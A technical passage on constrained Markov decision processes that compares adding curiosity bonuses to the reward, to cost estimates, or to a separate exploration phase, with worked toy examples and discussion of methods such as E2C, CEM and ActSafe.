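# Where to place curiosity bonuses in constrained Markov decision processes

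## Background on cost budgets, multipliers and curiosity bonuses

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must do a job well while keeping some kind of harm within a limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, use CMDPs for robots that must reach a goal without hitting anyone and network controllers that must carry traffic without missing their latency targets. In many of these problems, the reward for the job is so rare that an agent trying actions at random never finds it. A common remedy is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that are new to the agent. But the agent also knows least about the dangers of new states. The bonus and the limit can therefore conflict, and how badly they conflict depends on where in the algorithm the designer puts the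 bonus.

### The budget and its price

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a task reward r. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J_r(π) is the total task reward that π collects in an episode, on average. A CMDP adds a second signal, the cost c, which marks unsafe events (often 1 for a step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise), and a budget d. With J_c(π) for the expected total cost of an episode, the problem is:

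max J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed penalty for every unsafe event. First, designers cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce the safety they want. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for a demand for safety during training, as opposed to at the end of it. With a budget, by contrast, an agent already below the limit gains nothing by becoming more cautious.

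An exercise in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) has two policies and a cost budget of 8. A bold policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and a cautious policy earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the bold policy, which exceeds the budget.

The standard way to solve a CMDP moves the limit into the objective. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

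The term λd is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose reward at each step is r − λc. The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. In the example, the bold policy scores 90 − 4λ and the cautious one 70 + 3λ. They tie at λ = 20/7, or about 2.86. The bold policy scores higher below that value and the cautious one above it.

Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm learns it, using the dual update:

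λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. The rule raises λ when cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when cost is below, and the max keeps the price from going negative, which would pay the agent for doing harm. (Later work borrows more elaborate rules from control engineering; *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the classic update as a special case of one of them.)

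Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the agent always plays whichever policy currently scores higher. It plays the bold policy for eight rounds, going 4 units over budget each time, and switches only when λ reaches 3.2. This toy example illustrates a real problem. Achiam points out that this rule guarantees only that the policy at convergence satisfies the constraint, so earlier policies may violate it. A faster update shortens the period of violation but, as Bista warns, can make the agent too conservative.

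### Why the best policy may toss a coin

After those eight rounds the toy agent never settles. The price drifts down to 2.6, the bold policy wins again, the price goes back up, and so on for ever. A smaller step size would not cure this, because neither policy on its own is the right answer. The cautious policy leaves 3 units of the budget unspent. If the agent instead tosses a biased coin before each episode and plays the bold policy with probability 3/7, its expected cost is exactly 8 and its expected reward is about 78.6, well above 70. (The toy agent's endless switching comes to the same thing: it plays the bold policy in three rounds out of every seven.)

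This differs from ordinary MDPs, which always have a deterministic optimal policy. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that one could find the optimal multiplier λ*, fix it, and solve the resulting MDP. At λ* the two policies in the example tie, so a solver may return either, but one exceeds the budget and the other leaves part of it unused. The exception is a budget so tight or so loose that either cost or reward dominates. With one constraint, a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough, as *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) shows for its own constrained problem.

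The coin also shows that the budget limits only the average cost. In three episodes out of seven the agent runs a policy whose expected cost is 12, yet the CMDP's constraint is still satisfied. Keeping the cost of every episode under 8 requires a different formulation.

For prices to work at all there has to be some slack. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, assume the Slater condition, which in the notation used here requires some policy π̄ with J_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for a positive ξ. The largest such ξ is the Slater margin: how far below the budget the safest available policy can keep its expected cost. Under this condition the best value of the priced problem equals the best value of the constrained one, and the optimal multiplier has a ceiling:

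λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ

In the example, where π* is the coin-tossing policy, the margin is 3 and the ceiling is (78.6 − 70)/3, which equals λ*. If the cautious policy's cost were 7.5 instead of 5, the margin would shrink to 0.5 and λ* would rise to about 4.4. Ding and colleagues also prove that, for a more careful version of the policy step and with exact gradients, the reward shortfall and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. Both are averages over the whole run, so individual policies along the way can still exceed the budget.

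In practice the agent has to estimate rewards and costs from data, usually with two separate critics. A reward critic predicts future task reward from a state and action, and a cost critic, Q_c(s, a), predicts future cost. The agent then prefers actions with a high value of A_r − λA_c, where A_r and A_c measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average in that state. Bista gives the example of a drone that serves mobile users, with λ = 4. Flying to a crowded spot at high power has A_r = 5.2 and A_c = 1.4, so A_r − λA_c is −0.4. Hovering has A_r = 2.8 and A_c = 0.2, which gives 2.0, so the agent prefers to hover even though flying has the higher reward advantage. Separate critics are convenient because λ keeps changing, and a single critic for r − λc would be out of date after every dual update.

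### Four kinds of curiosity bonus

None of this helps an agent that never finds the reward, and it may make matters worse. If r has been zero everywhere so far and λ has risen above zero, the agent does best by avoiding every costly state, including any on the way to the goal.

Curiosity bonuses give such an agent something to pursue in the meantime. In the simplest design, the agent maximises r + βi, where i is the bonus and the bonus coefficient β sets its weight. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives that could serve as i, but four kinds are enough for what follows.

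Visit counts are the most direct measure of novelty:

i(s) = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. When states are camera images, almost none of them recur, so the raw count is useless. Researchers then use a pseudo-count, which they get from a statistical model of past observations. They infer it from how much the model's probability for an observation changes when the model is updated on that observation once more.

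Prediction error is the measure behind random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced:

i(s) = ‖f̂(s; θ) − f(s)‖²

The target f is a neural network with random weights that never change. It turns an observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The predictor f̂ is a second network, and the agent trains its weights θ to reproduce the target's output on the observations collected so far. Networks tend to be accurate on inputs like those they trained on and inaccurate elsewhere, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar state. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits: the more examples of a digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on fresh images of that digit. They then turned to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards lie hundreds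 of steps apart even for a perfect player. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. (They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of its scale.)

Nearest-neighbour bonuses measure how far a state lies from others the agent has seen. In one common form:

i(s) = log(1 + (1/k) Σ_j ‖φ(s) − φ_j‖)

The function φ maps a state to a vector, and φ_1 to φ_k are the k stored vectors closest to it. Large distances mean that the agent has rarely visited that region.

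Ensemble disagreement uses several models of how the world responds to actions:

i(s, a) = (1/M) Σ_k ‖μ_k(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖²

Each of the M models predicts the next state, μ_k is the prediction of model k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. The models start from different random weights and train on the same data. Their predictions differ where data are scarce, and the bonus vanishes where there are enough data for them to converge. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) uses five such models.

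### Why a bonus should fade, and why some do not

Adding i to the reward changes the problem. A temporary change helps the agent find the task reward. A persistent one can keep the final policy from being the best one for the task, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They want bonuses to track epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. A bonus that also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself, may never reach zero because no amount of data removes that randomness.

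In the standard noisy TV example, an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next observation can keep collecting it indefinitely by watching static. RND removes part of this problem. Its target is a fixed function of the observation, so a screen that switches at random between two familiar pictures soon stops producing a bonus. A screen that never shows the same picture twice can still produce one, because the predictor keeps receiving inputs it has not trained on.

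Joseph and colleagues tested this case. In three gridworld tasks, they gave the agent a useless action that drew new random colours for the floor or an orb. RND and a nearest-neighbour bonus fell to almost no successes on all three. Disagreement bonuses kept working, since models that predict the average outcome can agree on the average of random colours. The contrast was less clear in other environments, where RND kept most of its coverage on a noisy button puzzle and the plain disagreement bonus did worse in a noisy maze. The paper's description of disagreement as "immune by construction" is therefore too strong for these results.

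Some bonuses are not meant to fade as the agent learns. An episodic bonus compares a state only with earlier states in the same episode, so it resets with each new episode, however well the agent already knows the state.

A curiosity bonus that fades with repetition does not guarantee that the agent learns anything worth knowing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with two modes. One reveals whether an alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. The other keeps the display flashing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. A count bonus on these observations shrinks each time one repeats, but over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus chooses the flashing display.

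### Three places for a novelty term

Harmful events are often novel. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, and it jumped when the agent lost a life and when it narrowly escaped an enemy. They also found that agents explored more rooms if "game over" did not cut off future bonuses, and they adopted that setting, which removes one reason to avoid dying. This is harmless in a video game, but it is the central difficulty under a cost budget, because states with a large i will often be states where c is above zero.

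A designer can add a novelty term to the reward, to the cost estimate, or only to data collection. The bold and cautious policies show how much the handling of the budget depends on this choice.

With the bonus in the reward, the agent maximises r + βi − λc. Suppose the bonus adds 7 per episode to the return of the bold policy, which explores more, and nothing to that of the cautious one. The value of λ at which the two policies tie then rises from 20/7 to 27/7. The multiplier has to rise further before the agent prefers the cautious policy, and it has to come down again once the bonus fades. The bonus does not distort the measured costs, however.

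A novelty term in the cost estimate changes what the agent believes about safety. An optimistic cost estimate is lower where data are few, so untried actions look safe enough to try. A pessimistic estimate is higher there, so the agent avoids those actions until it has evidence that they are safe. Suppose an optimistic estimate puts the bold policy's cost at 10 when it is really 12. If the dual update uses the same estimate, the agent will settle on using the bold policy three times in five, at a true expected cost of 9.2 against a budget of 8, until data correct the error. Pessimism avoids that overshoot, but it may keep the agent from trying the only actions that lead to the reward.

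The remaining option is to leave the bonus out of the learned policy's objective and have a separate behaviour policy pursue it and collect the data. Keller and colleagues train separate policies for the bonus and the task in this way, though without costs. Under this arrangement, the learned policy's λ* stays at 20/7. However, if the behaviour policy acts like the bold one, training episodes cost 12 on average, even though the learned policy's expected cost is 8. Achiam recommends judging safe exploration by the cost of everything the agent does in training, which in this case averages 12 per episode.

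## The case for adding the bonus to the reward and leaving safety to the multiplier

The simplest of these placements changes only the reward and leaves the rest of the Lagrangian method alone. The agent solves:

max J_r(π) + βJ_i(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_i(π) is the total curiosity bonus that π collects in an episode, on average. The Lagrangian becomes:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) + βJ_i(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

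The dual update needs no change, because it depends only on the measured cost. The design is attractive because whoever tunes the bonus can, in principle, ignore safety. The multiplier will settle at whatever value keeps the agent within the cost budget.

### Why the bonus cannot loosen the budget

The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d contains neither the reward r nor the bonus i, so the same policies satisfy it for every bonus weight β. Any policy that solves the constrained problem therefore has a cost of at most d, however large the bonus. A bonus may still lead the agent to use budget that it would otherwise have left unused.

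Consider an agent that chooses one of three routes in each episode, with a budget d of 0.2:

| Route | r | c | i | r + βi − λc at β = 0, λ = 2 | r + βi − λc at β = 1, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Side corridor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Without a bonus, the shortcut has the highest task return, but the constraint allows the agent to take it in only one episode out of five. The agent takes the known route in the others, for an average task return of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The optimal multiplier is λ* = 2, at which the shortcut and the known route have equal penalized return.

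With β = 1, the shortcut is worth 7 to the agent before it pays for the cost. The agent still takes it with probability 0.2, because the budget allows no more. The other four episodes are where things change. The corridor is now worth 2 and the known route only 1, so the agent spends those episodes in the corridor, and the task return falls to 0.6. The optimal multiplier rises to 5. For any β it is:

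λ* = 3 + 4β − max(1, 2β)

The first two terms are the shortcut's value, and the last is the value of the best zero-cost route. λ* rises by 4 per unit of β up to β = 1/2, and by only 2 per unit after that, because the best zero-cost route then earns a bonus too.

A fixed penalty would not adjust in this way. Suppose a designer subtracts 2.5 from the reward for each unit of cost, which is enough to keep an agent without a bonus on the known route. Adding the bonus with β = 1 gives the shortcut a score of 4.5, against 2 for the corridor. The agent then takes the shortcut every time and incurs five times the budgeted cost. The designer would have to retune the penalty whenever β or the scale of the bonus changed. Burda and colleagues warn that the scale of a prediction-error bonus can vary greatly between environments and during training.

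In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in general, because a requirement specifies a level and a penalty coefficient only sets a trade-off. In one experiment, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 numbers spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for a learned multiplier. None of the coefficients met the target, while 15 of the step sizes did, though they concede that a finer search might well find a coefficient that works. The multiplier's solution was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. The argument is stronger for curiosity bonuses. The classifier's objective stayed the same throughout training, but a curiosity bonus changes as the agent learns, so a penalty that suits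 the start of training may be wrong by the end.

The multiplier still needs a suitable update rule. Ramirez and colleagues also minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Every fixed penalty pushes x to one end of the range, much as a fixed penalty leads to one policy or the other in the bold-and-cautious example. The plain dual update fails on this problem too. It converges only with enough damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one.

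All of this applies to the exact constrained optimum. An agent with β = 1 and λ still at 2 would take the shortcut in every episode, so the guarantee offers little protection while λ is slow to adjust or if the designer has capped λ below 5.

### What the agent gains from the bonus

So far the bonus has only done harm, because the agent in the example already knows the reward on every route. Suppose instead that it has never taken the shortcut and assumes that r is 0 there. Without a bonus, it never leaves the known route and gets a reward of 1 per episode. With β = 1, it values the shortcut at 4, the corridor at 2 and the known route at 1, so it uses its cost budget on the shortcut. It finds the reward of 3 after five episodes on average, and its expected cost while searching is 0.2 per episode. Once the bonus is gone, its average reward is 1.4 per episode.

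A smaller bonus does even better. For β between 1/4 and 1/2, an untried shortcut beats the known route, but the corridor does not. The agent then tries the shortcut in one episode out of five and does useful work in the rest, so its true task return is 1.4 from the start. However, a designer would have little need for the bonus if they already knew enough to calculate this interval.

Something similar happens on real robots. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), a humanoid trained without a bonus barely lifted its feet because its policy was too cautious about falling, even though the reward function already rewarded lifting them. The researchers added an RND bonus with a weight of 2.0, computed only from foot positions and a scan of the ground's height, to encourage new foot placements on each kind of terrain. This work had no cost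 budget, so it cannot show how the bonus would interact with a multiplier. But a high λ produces the same kind of excessive caution, and here adding a bonus was a workable remedy.

### When the bonus does not go away

The budget also limits how much task return the bonus can cost. Let π* be the best policy within budget for the task alone, and π_β the best one with the bonus. Since π* was available to the agent that chose π_β, the latter must score at least as well on J_r + βJ_i. It follows that:

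J_r(π*) − J_r(π_β) ≤ β(J_i(π_β) − J_i(π*))

The task return lost is at most β times the extra bonus collected. In the three-route example with β = 1, the loss is 0.8 and the ceiling is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. If the bonus shrinks to nothing, so does the loss. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, note that designers generally intend novelty bonuses to affect learning only for a while and not the final result. (Their own method explores under a cost budget in a separate phase, before there is any task reward.)

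*CIM* (2022) points out that when an agent maximises state entropy, by spreading its visits as evenly as possible over the states, the bonus never fades to zero and the bias is permanent. Even a bonus that does fade can do harm while it lasts. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a map with task rewards at the top and novelty everywhere. The agent can increase its combined total of task reward and bonus by wandering along the bottom corridor, and it may settle into doing so. In the paper's Atari experiments, adding an RND bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but did substantially worse than task reward alone in James Bond.

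One repair is to reshape the bonus so that its total is the same under every policy. Potential-based shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and gives a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. Over an episode, everything cancels except the first and last terms. If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. (With discounting, the bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the same cancellation occurs.) In the Lagrangian, βJ_i is then a constant, so λ* and the best policies are the same as at β = 0.

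Novelty bonuses do not naturally have this form, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several ways to convert them. Generalized Reward Matching subtracts every unit of bonus before the episode ends. In the three-route example, it would add 4 when the agent enters the shortcut and subtract 4 when it exits. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) instead makes the potential depend on what the agent has learned as well as where it is. If that potential can only rise and has an upper limit, its increments eventually become too small to matter, and the agent ends up close to the best task policy.

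Neither guarantee implies that the converted bonus still helps. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, earlier corrections of this kind did no better than exploration without shaping. A later method, ADOPS, kept the benefit. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus so that actions that are worse for the task stay worse when the bonus is included. These results are for problems without a cost budget. In a CMDP, ADOPS would have to base this adjustment on the value of r − λc, which changes with every dual update.

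### Paying for novelty out of the safety budget

The main objection to the additive design is that the budget limits how much cost the agent incurs but not what it gets in return. In the three-route example, the agent at least earned task reward whenever it took a risk. If we add a fourth route, a ledge with r = 0, c = 1 and i = 8, then with β = 1 the ledge is worth 8 and the shortcut 7. The agent takes the ledge in one episode out of five and the corridor in the rest. Its expected cost is 0.2, which exactly meets the budget, and its task return is zero.

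More generally, an agent with a single budget uses it where r + βi exceeds the best safe alternative by the most per unit of cost. Novelty and task reward draw on the same budget, and β sets how much task reward a unit of novelty is worth. Once β exceeds 3/4, the agent chooses the ledge over the shortcut. The multiplier cannot prevent this, because the ledge and the shortcut have the same cost, so any λ lowers both scores by the same amount.

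There is some evidence that novelty would often outweigh danger. Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If so, the bonus for dangerous states can stay high long after the rest of the environment has become familiar. Their agent had no cost budget, but a budget would only have limited how often it interacted with these dangers.

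People often accept a risk because of what it brings. A company might tolerate an occasional near miss from a robot that is delivering parcels, but not from one that is exploring a new alley only because it is new. So it is not enough for a defender of the design to reply that the designer chose d and that an agent within d causes no more harm than the designer agreed to. A better reply is that early in training there may be no known task reward to use the budget on, and the agent has only novelty to guide it. That answers the objection as long as new states keep leading to task reward. Once they stop, the measured cost will not show the change, since it sits at d in both cases. The designer has to track the task reward and the bonus separately in the episodes that incur cost.

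### E2C and the claim of 50% fewer unsafe events

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) tests a version of this design on teams of cooperating agents. Its method, E2C, starts from MAPPO, a multi-agent form of a standard policy-learning algorithm. It adds a learned multiplier for each agent's own costs or for the whole team's costs. It also adds a bonus for observations unlike the agent's earlier ones, which raises the entropy of its observations.

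In the multi-rover tasks, where rovers must gather at points of interest, E2C sorts observations into coarse categories. It gives a bonus of 1/n for the nth observation in a category, scaled by the value of the points of interest. In the other tasks, the bonus is log(1 + D), where D is the distance to the k-th nearest earlier observation. Aydeniz and colleagues report the weighted sum r + βi, with a weight of 0.3, only for two simulated locomotion tasks. In the three particle tasks, which are small games against a learning adversary, they found that the bonus alone was enough and left out the task reward. The bonus is episodic in all of these tasks, so the bias that *CIM* describes can persist.

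Aydeniz and colleagues argue that an entropy reward changes the size of the policy's gradient but not its direction. The three routes are a counterexample, because at β = 1 the bonus changes the direction, moving the agent off the known route and into a corridor with no task reward.

In the rover tasks, teams of 6 to 10 rovers had to avoid collisions and received the task reward only at the end of an episode. E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO and halved the cost, which fits the headline claim of up to 50% less unsafe behaviour. However, unconstrained MAPPO has no multiplier. A constrained agent without the bonus might have cut the cost just as much, so the comparison gives little evidence about the bonus's effect.

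The comparison with C-MAPPO, which has the multiplier but no bonus, is more informative. With 6 rovers and a strict cost limit of 2, C-MAPPO had a slightly lower cost than E2C but did much worse at the task. Here the bonus improved the task return and did not improve safety. In two of the three particle tasks, C-MAPPO's agents tended to stand still early in training to avoid collisions, and they ended up failing, while E2C's agents learned to do well at low cost. In the third, every method did about equally well, though E2C with a team constraint got there in roughly half the steps. The locomotion tasks are the best result for the additive design, since E2C had both higher returns and lower costs there than the constrained baselines. (SAC-λ-IR, a single-agent method, combines a multiplier and an intrinsic reward in a similar way, and its results are part of the case for separate objectives.)

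Another baseline added policy entropy, a common exploration term that rewards randomness in the agent's actions. It did worst of all under the strict limit. Its agents could not meet the limit, and their multipliers kept growing. A bonus on observations avoids this problem, because an agent can seek out a new place without acting at random when it gets there.

Two shorter papers add a little evidence. *Entropy Seeking Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) introduced ESC, the predecessor of E2C. ESC used the count-based bonus and multiplied it by a value term whenever that term was positive. In tests with 8 rovers, it too halved collisions relative to unconstrained MAPPO. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2025) compared E2C with C-MAPPO on two particle tasks and again found that E2C performed the tasks better.

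Keeping the bonus active only while the agent meets its constraints would answer part of the objection about the budget. The descriptions of both methods suggest that they do this, and Aydeniz and colleagues write that agents resume exploring once the constraints hold. But the published pseudocode doesn't include this condition. E2C computes the bonus for every agent after every episode, just before it updates the multipliers, without first checking the cost. ESC likewise computes it at every step.

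The multiplier must therefore produce the behavior the prose describes. When cost is over budget, λ rises and the bonus counts for less relative to the cost penalty, but only where novelty has a cost. The shortcut and the ledge lose value as λ rises. The side corridor has no cost, so its bonus stays at full strength even while the agent is over budget, and a higher λ makes it more attractive relative to the shortcut. A real switch would also remove the corridor's bonus and send the agent back to the known route until its cost came down.

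## The case for giving exploration its own objective or phase

In the additive design, the agent used its entire cost budget on the ledge instead of the shortcut because β set a fixed exchange rate between novelty and task reward. A designer can avoid setting this rate by keeping the two quantities separate. The agent can explore with no task reward and reuse the resulting policy later, or explore for a set period and then switch to the task. The designer can also require a level of task performance and have the algorithm find a compatible bonus weight.

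### State entropy as the whole objective

Yang and Spaan designed constrained entropy maximisation (CEM) for an agent that will receive a task later but does not yet know what it is. The agent solves:

max H(ρ_π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The distribution ρ_π gives the average share of an episode's T steps that the policy π spends in each state. Its entropy H(ρ_π) is the average of −log ρ_π(s), weighted by ρ_π(s), and is highest when the agent divides its time evenly among the states.

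In the three-route example, with each route counted as one state, an agent maximizing entropy without a budget would take each route a third of the time. The budget of 0.2 limits the shortcut to one episode in five, and entropy is then highest if the agent splits the other episodes evenly, with 0.4 for the known route and 0.4 for the corridor. The optimal multiplier is log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69, in units of entropy instead of reward.

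If we add the ledge, which has the same constraint cost as the shortcut, the entropy-maximising agent takes each in one episode out of ten. It never abandons a route, because an extra visit adds more entropy the rarer the state is. It therefore tries the shortcut after ten episodes on average. But its policy performs the task poorly. On the original three routes, it earns a task return of 1.0, compared with 1.4 for the best policy within budget.

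Entropy produces this behaviour because it makes the value of a visit depend on how often the policy already goes there. A fixed score for each route would not. At best the scores tie, and then every mixture of routes is equally good, including one that leaves out the corridor.

In a continuous state space, the agent cannot tabulate ρ_π, so CEM estimates the entropy from distances. It collects N states and draws a ball around each one that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. If V_i is the volume of the ball around state i, the density there is roughly k/(N·V_i), and the estimate is:

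Ĥ = (1/N) Σ_i log(N·V_i / k) + a constant

CEM uses the same idea as the nearest-neighbour bonus, but it differentiates the entropy estimate directly with respect to the policy's parameters instead of giving a bonus at each step and training a reward critic on it. This requires estimating the entropy of a slightly altered policy from samples collected with the current one, so CEM weights each sample by how much more likely the altered policy is to produce it. These weights are reliable only for small alterations, so CEM stops updating once the two policies' state distributions differ by a set amount, and then collects new samples.

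### Two measures of cost in one algorithm

CEM uses one measure of cost to update the policy and another to update the multiplier. It updates the policy's weights θ by minimising:

−Ĥ(θ) + λ E[(π_θ(a|s) / π_θ′(a|s)) A_c(s, a)]

θ′ denotes the weights of the policy that collected the data. The cost advantage A_c comes from a cost critic with a discount factor γ, which gives later costs less weight. The usual dual update, however, adjusts the multiplier using the average undiscounted cost of the sampled episodes.

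Yang and Spaan argue that real budgets are rarely discounted. They give the example of an electric vehicle's battery, which does not hold more charge if the agent uses it later. But policy gradients based on undiscounted totals are very noisy when episodes are long.

Letting the policy and the multiplier follow different costs is defensible because the two measures are nearly proportional in long episodes. If costs arrive at a steady rate, the discounted total is the undiscounted one divided by T(1 − γ), which is 10 for T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99. Yang and Spaan prove that replacing the cost constraint with an increasing function of itself leaves the solution unchanged and only rescales the optimal multiplier. In this case λ* would be ten times as large. Nobody needs to know the factor in advance, because the dual update keeps raising λ until the real cost meets the budget. The argument depends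 on episodes being much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 here.

### A safe agent that hardly explores

Yang and Spaan tested CEM without any task reward in five environments, with ten random seeds each. In BasicNav, an agent moves around a plane with a hazard in the middle. MountainCar and CartPole are classic control problems with forbidden regions added. PointGoal and CarButton are simulated robot tasks with many obstacles and state spaces of 36 and 56 dimensions.

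The first of three baselines, MEPOL, maximises state entropy and ignores cost. The second, SAC-λ-RF, combines soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that favours random actions, with a learned cost multiplier. Its reward is always zero. The third, SAC-λ-IR, adds a nearest-neighbour bonus to the same learner.

MEPOL explored very well in every environment but broke the cost limit. Both SAC-λ agents learned safe policies and markedly raised state entropy in MountainCar and CartPole, but they failed to explore in BasicNav, PointGoal and CarButton. SAC-λ-IR, which uses the bonus, generally reached higher entropy than SAC-λ-RF, but maps of the visited states show that it still left much of the safe area uncovered in BasicNav and CartPole. Only CEM ended with both wide coverage and a cost within the limit.

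This is weaker evidence against the additive design than it appears. There was no task reward, so the bonus in SAC-λ-IR competed only with SAC's own incentive for random actions, and the experiment did not test what happens when novelty and the task compete. The learners also differ, since SAC reuses old data while CEM takes small steps on fresh data. The objectives, however, are closely related. *CIM* derives that the reward that pushes a policy towards higher state entropy is −log ρ_π(s) − 1, which a nearest-neighbour bonus approximates. The gap between CEM and SAC-λ-IR may therefore come mostly from how each one optimises entropy rather than from where the designer put the bonus.

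The result shows that an agent with a bonus and a multiplier can stay within its budget by visiting very few states, a failure that a cost curve would not reveal.

### Reusing the explorer as a guide

A separate exploration policy is useful only if it helps with a later task. Yang and Spaan tested this on PointGoal and CarButton with SaGui, a method in which a trained policy guides a student policy as it learns the task. SaGui adjusts how strongly it pulls the student towards the guide's behaviour based on how safe the student currently is, and it lets the guide take over when the student starts to act unsafely.

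The student guided by the MEPOL policy earned high rewards quickly but was not clearly safer than one learning from scratch. The researchers switched off the takeover for this student because its guide was unsafe. The student guided by the SAC-λ-RF policy was very safe but did worse at the task than a student with no guide. The student guided by the CEM policy learned quickly and stayed safe.

Yang and Spaan did not use SAC-λ-IR as a guide, so we cannot tell whether a policy trained with a bonus would have been as good a guide. The comparison with learning from scratch also starts after the guide has finished exploring, and CEM, like any method with a dual update, can exceed its budget during that exploration. The separate objective is most clearly worthwhile when one guide serves many tasks, because the guide then needs to be trained only once.

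### Exploring inside a worst-case budget

*ActSafe* (Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) splits training into an expansion phase, in which the agent learns how the world works, and a later phase, in which it pursues the task reward. The method is meant to keep the agent safe during exploration as well.

The agent knows the reward and cost functions but not the dynamics, meaning the rule f that determines the next state. From its data it builds a prediction for every state and action, with an uncertainty σ. All the rules that stay within a certain number of σ of the predictions form the set of plausible models. In episode n of the expansion phase, the agent picks its policy by solving:

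max over π in S_n and f in M_n of E[Σ_t ‖σ(s_t, π(s_t))‖]

M_n contains the models that have been plausible in every episode so far, and S_n contains the policies the agent considers safe. The reward is the agent's epistemic uncertainty, summed over the episode. The maximum is over models as well as policies, so the agent plans with whichever plausible model would take it where it is most uncertain.

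The safe set starts as S_0, a collection of policies that the designer already knows to be within budget. A new policy π joins if some π′ already in the set satisfies:

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P_n(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act. Suppose the budget is 8 and the cautious policy's true expected cost is 5, but its worst-case estimate is 7. Then the agent can trust only policies within a distance of 1 of it. If exploring with policies it already trusts brings the estimate down to 5.5, the agent can also trust policies up to 2.5 away.

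An agent that pursued only task reward would have no reason to explore beyond the initial set of policies. It would settle on the best policy in that set, even if a much better one lay just outside.

The set S_n is too hard to maintain for large problems. The practical version of ActSafe checks the worst-case cost directly:

max over π of max over f in Q_n of J_σ(π, f), subject to: max over f′ in Q_n of J_c(π, f′) ≤ d

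Q_n is the set of models that are plausible on the current data, and J_σ is the summed uncertainty from before. The agent judges each policy under two different models, the one in which it would learn most and the one in which it would do most harm. In the task phase, it replaces J_σ with J_r and keeps the constraint:

max over π of max over f in Q_n of J_r(π, f), subject to: max over f′ in Q_n of J_c(π, f′) ≤ d

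### What the theorem guarantees

As and colleagues prove two things about the idealised algorithm, both with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. The first is that every policy the agent runs, from the first episode on, has a true expected cost of at most d. This is much stronger than a guarantee about only the policy at convergence. The main step in the proof is that the true dynamics are among the plausible models, so the worst-case cost over those models is at least as high as the true cost.

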